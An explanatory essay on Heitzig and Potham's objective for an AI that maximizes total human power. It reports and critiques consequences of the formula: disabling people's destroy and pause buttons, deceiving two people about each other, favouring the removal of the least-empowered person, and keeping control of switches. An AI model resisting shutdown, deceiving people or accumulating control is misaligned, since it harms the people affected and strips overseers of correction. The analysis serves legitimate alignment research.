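This is soft maximization. With β_r = 5, the robot is 2^5 = 32 times as likely to choose an action whose Q is one bit higher than another's. Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximize fully, because its model of the world may be wrong and the measure probably misses some aspects of power. As a result, the robot sometimes takes actions that it rates as worse. In a supplement to the 2025 paper, they note that such a robot would, with some probability, flip even a switch that destroys the world. They suggest that it could plan as if it were prone to mistakes and then act more decisively.

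The long-term total could also serve as a limit instead of an objective. A robot could then assist its user in any way that was not expected to reduce total power below its present level. Since the limit applies to the total, it would still allow one bystander to lose power if other people gained enough.

### What changed between the two papers

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham required separability and inequality aversion, then chose the exponential as a natural function with both properties. Under the additional assumptions in the 2026 axioms, the exponential is the only possible form. The 2026 paper also leaves ξ open, whereas in 2025 Heitzig and Potham recommended a value of at least 1 and used 1.

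The 2026 paper treats time and risk more generally than the 2025 version. The 2025 version requires η to be above 1, so that taking turns scores higher in the example above, while the 2026 paper allows any positive η. The 2025 objective also has no ρ and takes the expected value, which is equivalent to setting ρ to 1.

The model of human behavior became less specific between 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 model, a person acts partly from habit and partly by imperfect planning, and expects the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say this pessimism is meant to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not to be realistic. Each commitment removes a bad possibility from the person's calculation. The 2026 framework accepts any model of how people with given goals behave, and includes habits and imperfect planning only as an example.

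The newer paper also assumes that no state can ever recur, which avoids a difficulty in the older one. When states can recur, a fallible person's behavior may not have a unique solution. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two states, in which the person could choose the better of two actions with a probability of 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72, each of which is self-consistent. A person who expects to choose badly later sees less value in choosing well now, and so does choose badly. Individual power would then depend on which solution the robot's algorithm found. States often recur in real environments, so the assumption doesn't solve the problem there.

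Small changes in the formulas can alter the robot's behavior. Both papers consider how often a robot should ask for confirmation before carrying out a command if the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99. The robot asks twice in the 2025 paper but once in the 2026 paper, only because the later paper also discounts the time that the first round of questions takes.

### The locked-door experiment

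The 2025 paper reports the only experiment in either version. On a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated person from their actual goal, a green square. The person could not open the door, but the robot could after fetching a key. The robot had no information about the green square, and every open cell counted as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would try to reach each cell. To speed this up, the person received small rewards for getting closer, which were not part of the robot's objective. In the second phase, the robot learned to raise the long-term total, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, both discount factors at 0.99, and β_r rising to 5 during training.

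Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times with different random seeds. Each time, it went to the key, picked it up, unlocked the door and then moved aside so the person could pass. Each step was useful because it led to a state in which the person could reach more cells, although the robot received no separate reward for any of them.

The experiment had only one human, so it does not test the aggregation across people. The sum, the product, the minimum and the exponential rule all rank a single person's situations in the same order, so the robot would have had the same reason to open the door under any of them. With one person, ξ appears in the formula only in the product ξ · η, so it affected only how the robot weighed one moment against another.

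The result shows that a robot can learn a sequence of helpful steps from individual power alone, at least on a grid small enough to store a value for every state. Heitzig and Potham expected the first phase of training to work reliably in larger environments too, but were less certain about the second, in which the robot's policy and its estimate of the person's power each change in response to the other. An experiment to test the rule for combining people's power would need at least two people and something they cannot both have, such as a key that can open either of two locked doors but not both.

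## What maximizing total human power would do to groups

The locked-door experiment had only one human, so nobody has observed how Heitzig and Potham's formula would treat a group. They prove some consequences of the formula and offer others as conjectures. Much of the rest follows by arithmetic from the total shortfall, the sum of 2^(−ξ·I) over all people, which the robot tries to keep small.

### How many people can outweigh one person's last choice

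*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves a corollary about a person who falls from 1 bit to 0, losing their last choice between two options. If k other people also start with 1 bit each, and k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to those k people can make up for the loss. Before the change, the k + 1 people each have a shortfall of 2^(−ξ), which adds up to at most 1. Afterwards, the person without a choice has a shortfall of 1, and the others still add a little however much they gain, so the total exceeds 1.

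The limit is exact, and the protection can fail with just one more gainer. At ξ = 1, the corollary covers only one gainer. Suppose three people have two options each, for a total shortfall of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If one of them drops to a single option while the other two rise to five each, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the robot prefers the change. The same is true whenever both gainers end up with more than four options (2 bits).

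Protecting one person against k gainers therefore requires a ξ of at least log2(k + 1), which is about 6.7 for 100 gainers and about 33 for eight billion.

At any fixed ξ, a large enough group can outweigh a person's last choice. This fits poorly with Heitzig and Potham's appeal to minimal individual rights, because people usually understand a right as something that holds however many others would benefit from violating it. They chose ξ = 1 in 2025 to protect that last choice, but their argument compared the person with only one other person.

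The corollary applies to more than the loss of someone's last choices. Adding the same number of bits to everybody never changes the ranking, so the same limit applies if one person falls from 11 bits to 10 while k others start at 11. Someone with few options is protected because other people have more. If the others start with 10 bits each, they have little shortfall left to remove, so at ξ = 1 it takes gains to more than 512 of them to outweigh one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. A ξ of about 3.3 would be enough to keep gains to eight billion such people from outweighing that fall.

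Small gains can add up too. Under the sum of bits, 71 people who each went from 14 options to 15 could outweigh one person's fall from 128 options to one. Under the exponential rule, outweighing the same loss takes 209 people at ξ = 1 and 1,521 at ξ = 2. That protects the one person better, but small gains across a city could still outweigh the loss.

### Dividing resources between two people

In both papers, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that divides a resource between two people. The best split depends on how many bits of power, f(m), a person gets from m units. They show that the robot splits the resource equally if each further unit adds as much power as the one before (constant returns) or less. They think constant returns are plausible for money that people can spend on getting others to make choices in their favor.

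The result can reverse when small amounts are useless. The table shows the total shortfall at ξ = 1 for four units in two cases. In the first, each unit gives one bit. In the second, a person gets nothing from one or two units, 1 bit from three, and 2 bits from four.

| Split | Every unit gives one bit | Three units needed to gain anything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
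| 4 and 0 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

In the first case, the equal split has the lowest shortfall. (Under a sum of bits, all splits would tie at 4 bits.) In the second, all four units go to one person for every value of ξ, because an equal split leaves both people with nothing. Giving everything to one person is hard to fault here, but the rule doesn't determine which person, and a robot that breaks ties the same way each time would always favor the same one.

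With a smoother f, the value of ξ does matter. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot divides one unit, and each person's power in bits is the square of their share, so half a unit gives only a quarter of a bit. At ξ = 1, the robot gives everything to one person. By the same formula, it would split the unit equally once ξ exceeds about 3.5. In another example, they add a term that makes having nothing extremely bad, and one person gets a share of about 14%.

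They also describe a world with many yes-or-no features. Each feature has an agent who flips a coin to decide it unless somebody pays one unit of money for a particular choice. Money does not always have diminishing returns in this model, but they report that an equal split is still best when the number of units is even.

All these examples assume that both people gain the same power from the same resources. Suppose Anna gains one bit per unit, while Ben, because of a disability, gains only half a bit. With six units to divide, maximizing the sum of bits gives everything to Anna. The exponential rule at ξ = 1 gives her 2.67 units and Ben 3.33, so she has 2.67 bits and he has 1.67. As ξ grows, the split approaches two units for Anna and four for Ben, which gives them 2 bits each. The rule therefore compensates Ben for part of his disadvantage, and does so more fully when ξ is larger.

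### Stronger protection makes gridlock more likely

The need for a large ξ in large groups conflicts with the need to get anything done. In the one-lane corridor, the two people have 2 bits each while they wait, 3 bits and 1 bit while one passes, and 3 bits each afterwards. With ξ, η and ρ all at 1, the total shortfall is 0.5, 0.625 and 0.25, respectively. Opening a gate beats waiting forever if

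0.625 × (1 − γ^k) + 0.25 × γ^k < 0.5

which means that γ^k must exceed 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant lets someone through if the passage takes at most 10 steps. The limit was 6 steps under the minimum and 17 under the product.

A higher ξ lowers this limit quickly. The table holds η and ρ at 1 and also lists the number of gainers the corollary covers.

| ξ | Gainers who cannot outweigh a last choice | Longest passage the assistant allows |
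|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 steps |
| 2 | 3 | 4 steps |
| 3 | 7 | 2 steps |
| 4 | 15 | 1 step |
| 5 | 31 | none |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | none |

At ξ = 5, the assistant keeps both gates shut even if the passage would take only one step. It is more hesitant than an assistant that maximizes the minimum because its formula adds up shortfalls over time, while the other assistant's adds up bits. When one person's options halve, their shortfall at ξ = 5 grows 32-fold, and later gains can remove only the small shortfall that existed before.

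A lower η reduces this problem. At ξ = 33 and η = 1/33, the assistant allows passages of up to three steps. The limit rises to six, the same as under the minimum, as η approaches zero. Only the 2026 version permits such values. A designer who wants strong protection between people should therefore not apply the same strength between moments.

The robot maximizes only softly, so randomness can also end the gridlock. At ξ = 1 and β_r = 5, as in the locked-door experiment, and with a passage of 12 steps, the robot is almost as likely to open a particular gate as to keep both shut. People would then get through before long, even though letting them through scores lower on the robot's objective. At ξ = 33 and η = 1, the two actions differ so much in value that the robot would practically never open a gate.

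### Taking turns and the order of aggregation

If only one person can have most of the options at any moment, people might want to take turns, but the formula gives the robot no reason to arrange this. It combines power across people first and then across time, so (3, 1) bits followed by (3, 1) gets the same value as (3, 1) followed by (1, 3). At each step, one person has 3 bits and the other has 1, and anonymity makes it irrelevant who has which. This holds for every value of ξ, η and ρ.

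An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the reverse order. It first combines each person's power over time into a lifetime figure and then combines these figures across people:

L_h(s_t) = −log2 E[(Σ_u γ_rh^(u−t) · 2^(−η · I_h(s_u)))^ρ]

L′(s_t) = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ · L_h(s_t))

The discount factor γ_rh can differ between people, for example to reflect their life expectancy.

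This example uses ξ = 2 and η = ρ = 1, without discounting. If the first person is ahead at both steps, their shortfall over time is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25 and the second person's is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Raising each to the power ξ and adding them gives a penalty of 0.0625 + 1, or about 1.06. If they take turns, each has a shortfall of 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and the penalty is 2 × 0.625², or about 0.78. Taking turns therefore scores better under the reverse order. With ρ = 1, this holds whenever ξ exceeds 1. The two plans tie at ξ = 1, and keeping the same person ahead scores better when ξ is below 1.

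Lotteries have a similar effect. If the robot draws lots once to decide who gets 3 bits and who gets 1, the reverse order at ξ = 2 gives a penalty of about 0.20, compared with 0.27 if the same person is certain to get the 3 bits. The original order gives the same value in both cases.

But a robot that prefers a plan with turns may not carry it out, because L′ counts only present and future power. At the second step, the robot has no record that the first person has already had a turn, so (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally good again. If it replans at every step and always lets the same person start, the other person never gets a turn, as in the simulated household, where each new plan could postpone the compensation. To follow through on the turns, the robot would need the state to include each person's past power.

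Heitzig and Potham give pragmatic reasons for combining people first. Doing so gives a figure for humanity's total power at each moment, useful for comparing generations or for comparing humans with AI. It also provides a step-by-step reward that standard reinforcement learning can handle, and suits a rule that limits what the robot may do while it assists someone. They note that applied economics mostly combines people first for long-term questions such as climate policy, while philosophers of welfare more often combine the moments of each person's life first.

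### Who belongs to the group

The total power P falls with every added person, so a robot could raise it by removing someone, and would raise it most by removing the person with the fewest options. In the intermediate arrangement of the building, where A, B and C have 5, 5 and 2 bits, P is 1.68 at ξ = 1. Without A it would be 1.83, and without C it would be 4. If C stayed in the set but lost all options, P would fall to −0.09. A robot that could change the set would therefore gain most by removing C, the person the rule is supposed to protect.

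Dividing the total shortfall by the number of people would not fix this, because the average falls when someone with a large shortfall leaves. In the intermediate arrangement, the average is 0.104, and without C it drops to 0.031. The set of people has to be fixed in advance, so that a person who leaves the building, loses consciousness or dies still counts.

Even then, the formula gives very different fates the same score. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person in a permanent coma has one attainable goal, staying alive, and therefore has 0 bits. Someone locked in a cell with nothing to choose also has 0 bits. If a dead person also counts as having one goal that is met, the robot has no reason to rate their death as worse than lifelong confinement.

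Fixing the set leaves open who should be in it from the start. Leaving out a bystander brings back the problems of the user-only objective. Including people who don't exist yet is also difficult, because each new person lowers P, even one with plenty of options. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that very large settings raise problems of population ethics and of identifying who counts as human, but don't propose a solution.

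The robot's own power does not count toward the total, and it can grow as a result. In one example, the robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, and fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels a human can read. The robot immediately hands over the switches with readable labels because this raises the person's power. It keeps the rest, since handing over switches the person can't use would only delay the next box, so it ends up controlling more of the world than the person does. Heitzig and Potham question whether this is a problem as long as the person's power also increases.

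The size of the group also affects whether the robot allows people to stop it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* finds that a robot helping a single person who can press a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. It might disable the pause button too if it expected many pauses or if its help was very valuable.

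The more people rely on the robot, the less likely it is to let any one of them pause it. Suppose ten people each have twice as many options while the robot is running, and one of them has a pause button, which gives that person one more bit of power. With ξ = η = 1, the robot would leave the button working only if it expected to be paused less than about 5% of the time. That limit would fall to 0.05% with 1,000 people, and there would be no limit with only one.

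### The means to harm others

Giving one person more options can threaten someone else. Heitzig and Potham calculate a case of self-harm, in which the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Without the pill, the person has the equivalent of 100 options, and having it adds v, which is less than one option. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at any step is below about v in a million.

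They expect the robot to be even less willing to give people the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality. They offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, and the simplest case does not support it. Suppose Anna and Ben have 100 options each, and Anna asks for a tool that could permanently leave Ben with one. At ξ = 1, using it would raise Ben's shortfall from 0.01 to 1, practically the same increase as if Anna harmed herself. The robot would therefore accept about the same level of risk in handing over the tool as in handing over the pill.

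The number of possible victims makes a bigger difference. If one use would leave 1,000 people with a single option each, the acceptable chance of use is about 1,000 times lower. The formula would also count losses that come before any attack, such as when Ben stays home because he knows Anna has the tool. All of this depends on the robot's model of human behavior. If the model underestimates how often people attack each other, the robot will hand out weapons too freely.

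### False beliefs that raise everyone's total

A robot can also raise total power by misleading people about one another. Heitzig and Potham construct a game in which two people, here called Anna and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives their chances of reaching their goals.

| Choices | Anna's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Anna cooperates, Ben defects | 1/3 | 1 |
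| Anna defects, Ben cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total shortfall is 10 with correct beliefs and about 3.6 with the false ones, so the robot deceives them.

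The deception gives both people a better chance than they expected, but whoever would have defected is worse off, because their chance falls from certainty to three quarters. The preference for deception does not come from inequality aversion. Both the sum of the two people's bits and the minimum would also favor it, because individual power depends on how people act and does not account for whether their beliefs are true.

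Heitzig and Potham say that the better total might justify the manipulation, but they also suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects them to do. This would discourage lying and give the robot a reason to share its predictions. However, the designer would have to choose the penalty's weight, and a large enough gain in power would still outweigh it. If the robot could instead help Anna and Ben make a binding agreement to cooperate, they would have the same chances without being deceived. Without the penalty, though, the formula would score both methods equally.

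### A limit that may be impossible to meet

Some of these problems come from making total power the robot's goal instead of a limit on how it may assist its user. In the version of such a limit that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* spells out, an action is permissible if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−η · P(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

The left side is the sum of discounted shortfalls the robot expects after the action, and the right side is what that sum would be if today's total power lasted forever.

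Heitzig and Potham warn that requiring long-term power never to fall might be impossible to satisfy, and the same can happen here. Suppose two people have 3 bits each today, but a lift is about to break down and leave them with at most 2 bits each. With ξ = η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the right side is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. The lowest value the robot can achieve on the left is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is above the limit, so no action is permissible, including doing nothing. The designer would have to add a fallback, such as choosing the action that comes closest to the limit.

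The limit can also be too easy to meet. Once the lift has broken, the lower level becomes the standard, so the robot has no duty to repair the lift. The robot could use the initial level as the standard instead, but the limit would then be impossible to meet after any lasting loss that nobody could have prevented.

A limit does not remove gridlock. In the corridor, keeping both gates shut meets the limit exactly. The robot may open one for passages of up to 10 steps, but it has to do so only if its user wants to get through. For longer passages, the limit forbids opening a gate even if both people ask.

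### The debate over empowering humanity as a whole

Participants in an online debate about AI alignment raised many of these questions without using a formula. They were discussing a proposal that an AI can maximize the empowerment of humanity and does not need a detailed model of human values. The proposal argues that more power helps with almost any long-term goal, so an AI that gives people power also serves their goals, whatever they are.

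One objection was that people often want to use up their options. They spend money on a good meal, have themselves tied to a tree in a protest, or, in extreme cases, want to die. An AI that maximizes their empowerment would try to stop them. The proponent conceded the point for short-term wishes and suggested combining empowerment with learned human values. The proponent thought an ideal AI would prevent suicide anyway, but added that an AI empowering all of humanity might tolerate some suicides because they would hardly lower total empowerment.

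This last reply also implies that the AI has little reason to prevent the death of someone who wants to live, since one person's death hardly lowers the total either way. The morally important fact is whether the person consents, and a total of people's power contains no information about that.

Another critic argued that societies deliberately limit power for safety, with fences on stairs, restrictions on drugs and bans on weapons. The critic added that it would be terrible if an AI taught people an easy way to build a nuclear bomb in a garage. The proponent answered that death and disability are the greatest losses of empowerment, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would put up the fences itself. The critic objected that this requires a model of human mistakes. The proponent replied that the AI needs only its own, better predictions, since it can foresee a child falling down the stairs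 even if the child does not understand why the fence is there.

The critic seems right. To foresee the fall, the AI has to predict that the child will make a mistake, so it needs a model of human mistakes like the one in Heitzig and Potham's measure. The proponent is right that a long horizon would make an AI cautious about weapons, as the calculation with the pill suggests, but how cautious depends on that same model.

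A further objection involves a person in front of a box that encrypts their every move and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be enormous, but, as with the useless toggles, they could not use it to get anything they want.

The proposal offered little on how to combine people. The proponent was unsure whether the question might need an approximate solution to collective decision-making or whether it might be enough to treat humanity as one coordinated agent. The second idea, like any rule that treats everybody as one person, ignores how power is divided.

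*Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of defining power. It proposes that an AI should instead maximize the diversity of states in the universe, with attention to the long term. This avoids measuring anyone's power, but it is even further from addressing who has options, since the universe could be diverse while some people in it have no choices.

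### Results with several people

The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on estimating the measures in large environments and testing the approach. The companion paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, and no published experiment applies the formula to several people.

The closest follow-up, the November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, also covers only one human. It doesn't claim that any of its three measures (empowerment, individual power, and how much a person's behavior reveals about their goal) is a safe objective by itself. In random simulated environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time, so a result about groups based on one measure may not hold for another. The paper also mentions a manuscript on what each measure would reward, including how an assistant with an objective based on attainable goals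 could manipulate that objective's list of goals.

Researchers have made more progress in scaling up empowerment for single agents. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state, and train the agent to seek states that are good starting points for many skills. An agent trained this way built a house in Crafter, a simulated world of gathering and building. But the agent was increasing its own empowerment and had no people to assist, so the work did not involve combining the empowerment of several people.

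These results do not address groups too large for the robot to evaluate everyone. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could then estimate the total shortfall from a random sample. Sampling works well for an average, but an inequality-averse total can depend almost entirely on a few people. Suppose that one of 8,000 people has 0 bits and everybody else has 10. At ξ = 2, that one person accounts for more than 99% of the total shortfall. A random sample of 100 people would include them about once in 80 attempts. Otherwise, the robot would conclude that nearly everyone was doing well.
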